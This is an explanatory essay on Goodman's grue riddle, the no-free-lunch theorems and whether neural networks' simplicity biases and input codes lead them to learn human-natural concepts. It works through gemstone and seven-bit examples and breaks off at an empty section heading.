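# Whether neural network simplicity biases favor human-natural concepts over grue-like ones

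## Grue, no-free-lunch theorems and what a learner must add to its examples

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The examples alone never determine what the network will do with other inputs, because any finite set of examples fits both the concept its author had in mind and many others that differ from it only on cases outside the set. Which concept the network learns depends on its design and training. Among the functions that fit the data, networks tend to learn ones that score low on some measure of complexity, and researchers often call such tendencies simplicity biases. A concept that is simple for a network may not be natural for people, meaning one they readily learn, name and extend to new cases.

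A small neural network could learn to classify gemstones from examples that each record a stone's colour, the date someone examined it, and a label. The label is 1 for emeralds, which are all green in this collection, and 0 for sapphires, which are all blue. Every date falls before some moment T, say 1 January 2030. After the network has learned to label all the examples correctly, someone enters a green emerald with a date in 2031. A person would expect the label 1, but nothing in the examples requires it.

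### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He invented the predicate "grue", which is true of green things examined before time T and of blue things not examined before then.

| Stone | Examined | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green emerald | before T | yes | yes |
| Blue sapphire | before T | no | no |
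| Green emerald | after T | yes | no |
| Blue sapphire | after T | no | yes |

An emerald examined in 2025 and found green is grue permanently, while an emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is grue only if it is blue, so no stone has to change colour to stay grue. As long as T lies in the future, every green emerald on record is also grue, and the record fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations predict different colours for the next emerald dug up after T. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people take its observed instances to support applying it to unobserved ones. His riddle is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not.

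Goodman's riddle goes further than the problem of induction David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. Goodman argued that even if we knew they would continue, we wouldn't know what to predict, because the emeralds seen so far fit the green and grue patterns equally well. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, judges that after seventy years no solution is widely accepted, and that many philosophers doubt one exists.

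Goodman argued that whether green is a simpler hypothesis than grue depends on the language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) recounts. In English, the definition of grue needs a date and a second colour, and green seems to need neither. A speaker could instead start from grue and bleen, where bleen is true of things examined before T that are blue and of other things that are green. For that speaker, green is the contrived term, true of grue things examined before T and of bleen things not examined before T. The two sets of definitions mirror each other, so any complaint about the form of one, such as that it mentions a date or joins two conditions with an "or", also applies to the other after translation.

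The philosopher Richard Swinburne disputed that green and grue are perfectly symmetrical. He observed that a person can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell that it is grue without knowing it, whichever word their language treats as basic. That seems a good reply for people, who can see colours. For other learners, the answer depends on what they can sense. Somebody chooses a neural network's input code, the features used to represent its examples, and that choice can change which rule is simpler. Scorzato's own proposal is similar to Swinburne's. He notes that anyone can gather all the assumptions of a theory into one symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which makes every theory equally short. He therefore proposes comparing only formulations whose basic quantities scientists could plausibly measure directly, with ordinary error bars.

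Even a mathematically exact measure of simplicity depends on a choice of language. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that one can redescribe any set of prior probabilities as a preference for short descriptions. For example, a hypothesis with probability 1/2 gets a one-bit codeword, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a ten-bit codeword. If a learner started out thinking grue was the most likely hypothesis, grue would have the shortest codeword, and the learner would count as preferring simplicity. Saying that a learner is biased toward simplicity therefore tells us almost nothing unless we also say how simplicity is measured.

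### What "natural" could mean

If simplicity cannot separate green from grue unaided, something else has to, and philosophers have looked for it in three quite different places.

Goodman distinguished "green" from "grue" by their record of past use. People have successfully projected "green" many times and have never projected "grue", so "green" is what he called entrenched and "grue" is not. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this offers little reassurance, because the record may reflect a historical accident. A network that starts from random weights and sees only colours and dates has no such record, so entrenchment gives no reason to expect it to project "green". A language model's training text, however, is that record, or a good part of it, and in it "green" is common while "grue" appears mostly in the work of philosophers.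 On Goodman's account, then, human-like projection should come with exposure to human language and be weak or absent without it.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine looked to biology instead. People are born finding some things more alike than others, and in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". Ancestors who grouped green things together benefited. Quine added that the inborn standards are only a start, and that science gradually replaces them with its own. A network has no such ancestors, and its standards of similarity come from its architecture and its data. On Quine's view, any match with the human standards would need a special explanation, such as engineers discarding designs that fail at tasks people care about. Buckner adds that Quine defended the inborn standards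 on purely practical grounds. Their success does not show that other standards would fail, and a network might do as well or better starting from a different set.

Evolution may explain how people got their particular standards of similarity, but it cannot be the source of all bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures born with fixed rules that assign one of 19 responses to each of 19 situations. Each day brings a new situation, and only the creatures with the right response survive. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, because the rules that passed the first three tests still disagree evenly about the next. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if the starting population was already biased toward the right sort of rules. Ebtekar and colleagues think the real one was, because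 molecules form simple computing arrangements more often than elaborate ones.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought the difference between green and grue lies in the world. In the 1980s he held that a few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that things which share one really do resemble each other, and that every other property is more or less natural depending on how long its definition is in terms of those. Grue is less natural than green because its definition in those terms is longer, whatever language people speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes the related notion of a natural kind as a grouping "that does not depend on humans", with the chemical elements as the standard example. Lewis made no prediction about learners. With the added premise that successful learners tend to find the divisions that really exist, his view would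 imply that networks and people with broad enough experience should arrive at the same concepts, even without shared ancestry or language. This should hold better for gold than for green, since colour categories depend a good deal on the human eye.

An experimenter can test these accounts against each other by varying how much human text a network is trained on and how much of the world its data cover.

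### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that Goodman's problem extends well beyond the word "grue". If one averages over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, weighting each equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected accuracy on inputs it has not seen. With two labels, that accuracy is one half.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, slightly altered here. A bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Each is either tasty or not. A learner has tried five of them and must label the other three as tasty or not.

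Three unseen bowls with two possible labels each leave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the labelling, all of which fit the five known labels. Each unseen bowl is tasty in four of the completions and not tasty in the other four. Whatever method the learner uses to guess the three labels, exactly one completion agrees with all three guesses, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. Over the eight completions, the learner gets 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 of 24 labels right, which is one half.

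The result does not depend on the learner's method, so a learner that always guesses the opposite of what a sensible one would guess does equally well. It does not depend on the five known labels either. They could have come out in 32 ways, and the count is the same for each, so the average over all 256 labellings of the eight bowls is also one half. Ebtekar and colleagues state that, with n inputs, m of them observed, and k possible labels, k^(n−m) labellings fit the observations, and k^(n−m−1) of those assign any given label to any given unseen input.

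Wolpert scores a learner only on unseen inputs, whereas much of learning theory scores it on all inputs. Over all eight bowls, a learner that memorised the five known answers would average 6.5 out of 8, or 81 per cent. Wolpert's scoring is the relevant one for asking which concept a network extends.

Ebtekar and colleagues also give a numerical example that is closer to grue. A learner must infer a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, from three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. One is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), whose extra product is zero at each observed point and which sends 0 to 9. Textbooks advise choosing from a small family of functions to avoid fitting accidents in the data, and the straight lines form a family of only 361. But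 there are also 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and the second function is one of them. Anyone who objects that this family is rigged is relying on a preference that the three observations did not supply. That preference may still be reasonable. It is easy to write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after one observation, but nobody could single out the cubic without already having all three. Ebtekar and colleagues base their own theory on this difference in what a learner with given background information can access.

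Machine learning researchers call what a learner adds to its examples its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. For a network, "prefer" means only that training tends to end at one function and not at the other. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses altogether, from a preference bias, which ranks the ones that remain. Large networks restrict very little. As the same paper recounts, they can fit a standard image collection almost perfectly even when its labels are random. Whatever keeps such a network from learning grue must therefore be mostly a preference bias.

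### How much the theorems matter

The weak point of Wolpert's result is the equal weighting, which treats a labelling with a clear pattern as no more likely than any particular run of coin tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald relay an objection critics made almost at once, that equal weights describe a random universe where nobody could learn anything. Wolpert held that whoever uses an algorithm has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer, fairly it seems, that Wolpert also had to justify the equal weights and never did. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weights, that every learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

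Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the equal-weight assumption on real data. Almost all strings of a given length resist compression, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Labels drawn with equal weight from all possible labellings would therefore almost always be incompressible too. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and ordinary data tables to well below the length of a plain list, and rejected the equal-weight hypothesis with extremely high confidence. They then argued that networks also favour compressible patterns. They converted tables on subjects such as airline delays into small images and trained a convolutional network, a type designed for pictures, on them. It generalised well although the images had no spatial structure. Even untrained copies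 of the language model GPT-2 with random weights produced short repeating sequences much more often than irregular ones.

This argument is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make machine learning hopeless, but it does much less against grue. In any ordinary programming language, the grue rule is only slightly longer than the green rule, since it checks the date and then tests for one colour or the other. Both rules belong to the tiny minority of functions that are compressible, so discovering that real data also belong there eliminates the random-looking completions but does not rule out green or grue. A change of language can reverse the small difference in length between the two rules.

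Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally to explanations of this type. Classical learning theory has theorems linking simplicity to good generalisation, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, measured by how few patterns of labels the class can fit. A class can be simple in that sense while every function in it is complicated. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, which is what claims about Kolmogorov complexity concern. The compression bounds that Goldblum and colleagues rely on are informative only if functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is a substantive assumption about the problems a learner will meet. That assumption may well be true, possibly because people collect and arrange data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, as Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss. If so, some of the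 agreement between networks and people could already be in the data before training starts, because people chose the categories.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms by arguing that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate functions, and that one can prove guarantees for these methods that hold whatever class the user supplies. Consider the rule "choose the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples". With N candidates and n examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the square root of ln(N)/(2n). For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is under three percentage points. If the rule instead chooses the candidate with the most training errors, its expected error approaches that of the worst candidate at the same rate. The first rule is therefore provably better than the second in this sense,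 despite the no-free-lunch theorems. No such proof supports the choice of class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg 2023) likewise holds that a justification relative to a class is available, but an absolute justification for any class is not.

This guarantee does not settle whether the gemstones are green or grue. If the class contains both the green rule and the grue rule, each makes zero training errors and the method has to break the tie. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Here every training stone is dated before T and the disputed stones are dated later, so the guarantee does not cover them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that in deep learning it is contentious where the method stops and the class begins, so there is no well-defined choice of class to defend.

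Neither reply, then, predicts what the network will do with the emerald from 2031. Somebody has to run it and look.

### Three kinds of rival concept

Before looking, it helps to separate the ways in which a network could go wrong, since people tend to call all of them grue.

A grue-like concept matches the intended one on every example seen but differs from it elsewhere, past a boundary that people find arbitrary, such as the time T in the definition of grue.

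Some rivals to the intended concept are ordinary human concepts. Suppose the records also note each stone's finish, and every emerald in the collection happens to be polished while every sapphire is rough. "Polished stone" then fits the labels as well as "green stone" does, and a person who saw the same collection might easily guess it. A network that learned "polished stone" would have learned a human concept, but not the one the trainer intended.

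Other rivals are statistical patterns that people do not perceive. Buckner describes a photograph of a panda to which researchers added a faint pattern of pixel changes. People still see a panda, but an image classifier labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner takes later experiments to show that classifiers respond to such patterns because the patterns help to predict the labels of normal photographs. If so, they also help to predict the labels of new photographs, which there is no reason to expect of a concept like grue that switches at an arbitrary date. The patterns may then even be projectible in Goodman's sense, although no human language has a name for them.

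Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a network could ignore arbitrary dates and still sort stones by their polish, or by something in the pixels that nobody has noticed.

The same kind of experiment can probe all of them. The experimenter trains a network on examples where two concepts agree, tests it on new inputs where they disagree, and records which concept its answers follow. People are then shown the same examples and asked about the same new inputs, because the continuation that seems natural to the experimenter may not be the one most people choose. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the network extends the same concept that people do.

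## One rule, two input codes: when a network learns green and when it learns grue

The gemstone example is small enough that we can calculate what very simple networks learn from it without training them. Let c be a stone's colour (+1 for green, −1 for blue) and t be the date (+1 for before T, −1 for after). The network should output +1 for an emerald and −1 for a sapphire. Every training stone has t = +1, so the only distinct training inputs (c, t) are (+1, +1), labelled +1, and (−1, +1), labelled −1.

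### Four stones in two codes

The simplest network has no hidden layers and outputs w₁c + w₂t + b, where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Fitting both kinds of example requires w₁ + w₂ + b = 1 and −w₁ + w₂ + b = −1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ + b = 0. More than one solution meets these conditions. Setting w₂ = 1 and b = −1, for example, fits the examples perfectly but rejects every stone dated after T, whatever its colour. The solution with the smallest norm (here, the smallest sum of squares) has w₂ = b = 0.

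Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Starting from zero, it reaches the same solution. The input t is +1 throughout training, so it acts like the constant, and w₂ and b always change by the same amount. They therefore stay equal, and since they must add up to zero, both are zero. The weights on (c, t) are then (1, 0), and the rule is "output c". The network outputs +1 for the green emerald from 2031, so it has extended green.

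Suppose the data had contained g = c × t instead of c. The value of g is +1 for grue stones and −1 for bleen stones.

| Stone | Examined | Colour code (c, t) | Grue code (g, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | before T | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| Blue | before T | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| Green | after T | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue | after T | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

The two rows from before T are the same in both codes, so the training data are identical. The same learner again finds the weights (1, 0), but these now implement the rule "output g". The network therefore extends grue, giving −1 to the green emerald from 2031, which enters as (−1, −1), and +1 to a blue stone from that year.

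This result holds for learners of any size or design. Given identical training files (and identical random numbers, if it uses any), a learner ends up with the same function in both codes. To extend green, that function must give +1 for (+1, −1) and −1 for (−1, −1) in the colour code, and the opposite answers in the grue code. No learner can extend green in both codes, so the claim that networks prefer green to grue is incomplete without a specified input code.

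Each concept is a linear rule in one code and an exclusive-or in the other. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the colour code, a stone is grue when exactly one of "green" and "examined after T" is true, and in the grue code, green is the same function of "grue" and "examined after T". No linear rule can compute an exclusive-or. In the colour code, a linear rule for grue would have to be positive for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). But its outputs for each of these pairs of inputs add up to 2b, which cannot be both positive and negative.

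### A network that could learn either rule

A network without hidden layers could not have learned grue from the colour code, so the fact that it learned green does not show a bias against grue. A fairer test needs a network that can represent both rules. The random features model can do this and is still easy to analyse. It has a layer of hidden units with fixed random weights, and training changes only the weights from those units to the output.

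If the hidden layer is very large and training finds the smallest-norm fit, the network labels a new stone by its similarity K to the training stones. Two stones are similar in this sense if they tend to activate the same hidden units. The output for a new stone x is

[K(x, emerald) − K(x, sapphire)] ÷ [K(emerald, emerald) − K(emerald, sapphire)],

where "emerald" and "sapphire" are the two training examples. In the colour code, the green stone from 2031 differs from the training emerald in one input, the date, and from the training sapphire in both. Most networks use hidden units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, an activation called ReLU. With random weights and constants of equal spread, the similarity is then 1 for identical stones, 0.503 for stones that differ in one input and 0.169 for stones that differ in two. The output is 0.334 ÷ 0.497, or about 0.67.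 The network extends green, though less firmly than it labels the stones it trained on. In the grue code the same stone is one step from the sapphire and two from the emerald, so the output is −0.67.

The preference also disappears if the hidden units square their inputs. The similarities for zero, one and two differences are then in the ratio 27 : 11 : 11, so one difference counts the same as two, and the output for the 2031 emerald is exactly zero in either code. The network therefore extends green only if the input code contains colour and the activation makes a single input easier to use than a product of two.

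These figures are derived, but researchers have run similar experiments. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on inputs of +1 and −1 while withholding certain combinations completely. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs. Its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product, so c has degree 1 and c × t has degree 2. If one input is always +1 during training, a learner can drop it from any product and still fit the data. Abbe and colleagues proved that random features models with suitable activations and many inputs approach the fit that puts as little weight as possible on high-degree products.

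They ran each experiment ten times, using 15 inputs. In one, the correct output was the product of two inputs, and training omitted every case where both were −1. The random features model and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, both learned something close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. This matches the product on the three combinations in the training data, but gives −3 instead of +1 on the fourth, so the preference for low degree led to the wrong answer. Ordinary networks with several hidden layers showed the same tendency more weakly. Similarly, a network trained on stones recorded by colour would probably learn green even if someone wanted it to learn grue.

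A function's degree depends on how its inputs are encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, extended the analysis to inputs that can take more than two values. When they encoded the values as evenly spaced points on a circle (+1 and −1 in the two-value case), random features models again learned the lowest-degree fit. When they used plain integers, neither those models nor transformers reliably did.

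### Which recodings a network ignores

Many changes of input code don't affect what a network learns. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, worked out which changes have no effect on a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the first hidden layer. Suppose we rotate all the data, both training and test, so that each new input is a mixture of the old ones. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. Each step of ordinary gradient descent then rotates along with the data, so the predictions are the same on average.

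This guarantee does not extend to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately, so its results can depend on how the inputs are coded. Li and colleagues list only reordering the inputs and flipping their signs as changes that do not affect Adam. Even reordering affects convolutional networks, because they slide a small filter across neighbouring pixels, and shuffling a picture changes which pixels are neighbours. This makes them better suited to some tasks, including one Li and colleagues constructed that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of examples. Any learner unaffected by rotating the inputs needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of inputs to learn the same task.

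The grue recoding is not on any of these lists. It leaves (+1, +1) and (−1, +1) in place and swaps the other two points. A linear map that leaves those two points in place must leave every point in place, so no rotation, reordering or sign flip can produce the grue recoding. If the four stones are drawn as the corners of a square, the green stones are at adjacent corners in the colour code and at opposite corners in the grue code. A straight line can separate two adjacent corners from the other two, but it cannot separate two opposite corners from the other two.

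When a recoding doesn't affect how a network learns, that can even prevent the network from generalizing as people do. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) describes networks trained on two-letter words made from the letters A to X, where AA, BB and so on are good and 48 mismatched pairs are bad. Most people would expect YY to be good and YZ to be bad. Suppose each letter in each position has its own input. Training never activates the inputs for "Y in second place" and "Z in second place", so swapping them changes nothing in the training data. If the order of the inputs doesn't affect how the network learns, it must give YY and YZ the same score, averaged over many training runs. The argument doesn't apply to a code in which letters share features, because Y would no longer be completely new.

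### Program length and weight size

Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid the dependence on codes because of the invariance theorem. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* states it, the shortest programs for x in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on x. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other.

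For short concepts, the constant can easily be larger than the difference in their lengths. Take a small language with colour built in, where the green rule is "return c" and the grue rule is "return c*t". Green is shorter by two characters, or 16 bits. In the matching language with grue built in, green is "return g*t" and grue is "return g", so grue is shorter by the same amount. Running a colour program in the grue language requires adding the line "c=g*t" at the top, which takes six characters with its line break, or 48 bits. The theorem guarantees that two concepts keep their order in both languages only if their lengths differ by more than twice the constant, which is 96 bits here. An interpreter for a full programming language usually takes hundreds of bits at least. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result, that choosing the right language can give the standard prior based on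 program length any form over sequences of a given length.

A recent theorem relates program length to the weights of neural networks. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly until they halt, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest norm of such a network that computes it is asymptotically K/log₂K, in units of the smallest possible weight. If the formula were accurate at K = one million bits, the smallest norm would be about 50,000 units.

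The proof shows that you can describe a network with N non-zero weights by listing those weights, using about log₂N bits to specify the position of each. It also shows that a network can store a program in the choice of which weights are non-zero, at about log₂N bits per weight. Musat concludes that the best possible solution under well-tuned weight decay compresses the data about as well as the shortest program does. Training may not reach that solution, and the theorem does not cover the path it takes.

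The result is a substantial reason to expect looped networks with small weights to compute functions with short programs, but it does not settle whether they favour green over grue. "Asymptotically" means that the ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 as K grows without limit. At a million bits, an error of one per cent would be 500 units, far more than a single multiplication by t should add, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a concept of a few dozen bits. The theorem also holds whether K is defined by the colour language or the grue language, because the two versions of K differ by at most a fixed constant, which disappears from the ratio in the limit. The function "copy the first input" also has the same smallest norm whether the first input records colour or grue.

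*Law without law* (2017) runs into the same difficulty with a theorem about observers. Roughly, if a computable yes-or-no test has come out "yes" for long enough, it will very probably keep doing so. But the theorem also covers a modified test that reverses its answer after some huge number of steps N. The two tests give identical results before step N, but they cannot both keep coming out "yes" afterwards. The paper answers that the theorem holds only once there are enough observations, so at least one of the tests has not had enough before step N.

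### Vocabulary, measurement and clocks

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by Aaronson, distinguishes how fast descriptions grow as learning problems get larger from how much a particular vocabulary adds to their length. Descriptions might be ten times longer without words for green and blue, or the increase might be much smaller, since a speaker can define the words once and then reuse them. Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect" that matters less as problems become more complicated.

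That seems right for a learner building a large theory, but the colour of the next emerald is a small-n question, and Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter there. Even a definition as short as the line "c=g*t", which takes six characters, reverses every prediction after T. The argument also requires a language that can express the definition, which a network without hidden layers does not have. Aaronson adds that grue goes "against the grain of the world", and that the real puzzle is why the world has that grain. A network with hidden layers could correct its predictions with either input code, but only by training on labelled stones from after T.

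Scorzato tries to distinguish green from grue by how they are measured. A single direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error, and the values it allows form one region without gaps or dents. Suppose an instrument with a slightly uncertain clock examines a green emerald very close to T. The possibilities fill one small box on a chart of colour against time, but that box splits in two on a chart of grue against time, because the stone is grue if the measurement came before T and bleen if it came after. Critics ask why an instrument couldn't be built to detect grue directly. Scorzato replies that it would either be less precise near T or need a new physical quantity, which would make the grue theory longer.

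Scorzato offers this as an account of how scientists choose theories, and it is a good argument about instruments, but it has much less force for a network. The training file contains +1s and −1s without margins of error, and its stones all date from well before T, where the box stays whole on both charts. A grue column calculated from a colour reading and a clock gives the network the same numbers as one from a direct grue detector.

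Swinburne's simpler objection is that grue, unlike green, requires a clock. Scorzato rejects the old claim that grue is unobservable, since a colour detector and a clock are enough to observe it. Swinburne's objection also works in reverse, because a learner given g and t needs t to recover the colour. If the network gets no date, the objection succeeds, but in favour of whichever property the input records, because the network can then represent only green from c or only grue from g.

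### What a shared sensor settles

In practice that column nearly always records colour rather than grue. Cameras measure light through red, green and blue filters that engineers chose to suit human eyes. Scorzato points out that records also favour colour because they often omit when someone first saw a stone. People and image classifiers therefore start from similar codes, in which a rule that switches at an arbitrary date takes an extra step. This is probably the best reason to expect networks to avoid grue itself.

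Ebtekar and colleagues generalize this idea. They propose measuring simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", which includes everything a learner can already access, such as its sensors, software and stored data. For a system with a camera, colour is readily available, while grue requires a clock and the value of T. The engineer who builds the system largely determines its vantage point, which therefore includes some of the engineer's own concepts.

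They also prove a guarantee for an ideal learner that has unlimited computing time and favours programs that are short from its vantage point. Over a sequence of observations, its total prediction error exceeds any rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant. If emeralds turned out to be grue, and specifying this took 30 extra bits, the ideal learner's total error would be at most about 30 bits higher than that of a rival with the grue rule built in from the start. This limits the extra error from being wrong about grue over many stones, but it does not determine the prediction for the first stone after T.

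A shared sensor has several limits. It does not determine the learner's own preferences, and the network with squaring units favoured neither green nor grue even in the colour code. Removing the date column still leaves information about the date, because old photographs differ from new ones in resolution and in what they show. The camera also records a stone's polish as readily as its colour, so a network could use the same sensor as people and still learn "polished" instead of "green". Finally, the camera only approximately matches the eye. Its files preserve small differences in pixel values that people do not notice, including the kind that led an image classifier to label a panda a gibbon.

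## Seven-bit functions: what an untrained network already prefers

The gemstone networks had two inputs, few enough to work through by hand. Seven inputs x₁ to x₇, each 0 or 1, have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination. That makes 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A moderately large network can compute any of them, but its architecture can still make some far more likely than others, and researchers can measure this before training.

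### Drawing functions at random

The method is to draw all the weights at random, run the 128 inputs through the network and record the 128 outputs, which identify one function. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the prior over functions, the probability that a network with random weights computes each function. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a hundred million draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

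Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran this experiment in 2018, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They found that the functions' probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude and that simple functions are the most common. Their measure of complexity, K, is based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is related to the method used in zip files. A program lists the 128 outputs in a row, ordered by counting up through the inputs in binary, and cuts the row into pieces. Each piece is the longest possible copy of earlier digits, plus one new digit. K is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the row forwards and backwards, times log₂128 = 7. A row with no pattern has a K well over 100.

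The probability of a function f was roughly at most 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves this upper bound. A simple function can still be rare, because the formula sets no lower bound.

Part of the preference is for lopsided functions, which give the same output on most inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and others, 2019) proved that this preference grows with each added layer of ReLU units in infinitely wide networks. The paper also found a further preference among functions that output 1 on the same number of inputs, and in some cases it clearly favoured simpler ones.

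### Weakening the preference

Untrained networks are more likely to produce simple functions, but this alone does not prove that the preference is why trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference and measuring the effect on accuracy. Their network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used the tanh activation, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its spread from 1 to 8. When the spread is small, in what physicists call the ordered regime, two inputs that differ in one bit stay similar as they pass through the layers. When it is large, in the chaotic regime, each layer magnifies the difference until their outputs are almost unrelated.

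At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was still too weak to offset the number of complicated functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so a prior that falls as 2^(−K) gives every level of complexity roughly the same total probability. The network with a spread of 1 had a nearly flat distribution across complexity levels. If the prior fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions at K = 120 would together be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely as those at K = 20.

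The researchers then chose a target function, trained each network on a random 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the chaotic network made many more errors than the one with a spread of 1. It tended to settle on functions more complex than the target, whereas the other network usually found something simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. For comparison, a learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data gets about half the test inputs right, whatever the target.

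The spread of the starting weights could also affect accuracy in another way, such as by changing how gradient descent proceeds. To check, the team predicted the results without using gradient descent. They used Bayes' rule, which multiplies a function's prior probability by its likelihood, here the chance that it agrees with every training label. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. The team grouped functions by complexity and multiplied each group's prior by the average likelihood of its five most accurate members. The predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks in both regimes, for 32, 64 and 100 examples.

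They could not do the full calculation for images because there are far too many functions to group. But when they trained similar networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small colour photographs, a larger spread or more layers again led to more errors.

These experiments are good evidence that the prior matters, at least for small fully connected networks. They also show that the prior helps only when the target is simple, as the no-free-lunch theorems require.

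### Counting weights that generalise

Mingard, Rees and colleagues in effect treat training as a random choice among the weight settings that fit the data. According to the related volume hypothesis, among settings with no training errors, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find good settings mainly because they are common.

Tests of the hypothesis have produced conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe one experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network fitted its training set. The resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Another group estimated the volumes with methods from molecular physics and found that typical weight settings with low training error often did as well as trained networks, or better. But the second group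 used far more training examples than the first experiment, which used at most 32.

Pakman and colleagues looked at sizes in between. They trained three small convolutional networks, with 76,000 to 152,000 weights each, on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Each weight could only be +1 or −1. Even the smallest network has about 2^76,000 possible settings, too many to check, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. They kept a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steered the walk toward combinations with low estimates. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show the relative number of settings with each combination.

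The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. For a concept learned from a few dozen examples, the prior may therefore poorly predict what a trained network does, because gradient descent adds a substantial bias. Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a setting of the weights "generalises well" depends on the test labels, but the prior over functions doesn't. In the gemstone case, the same weights generalise well if the test labels follow green and badly if they follow grue.

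### Networks as logical formulas

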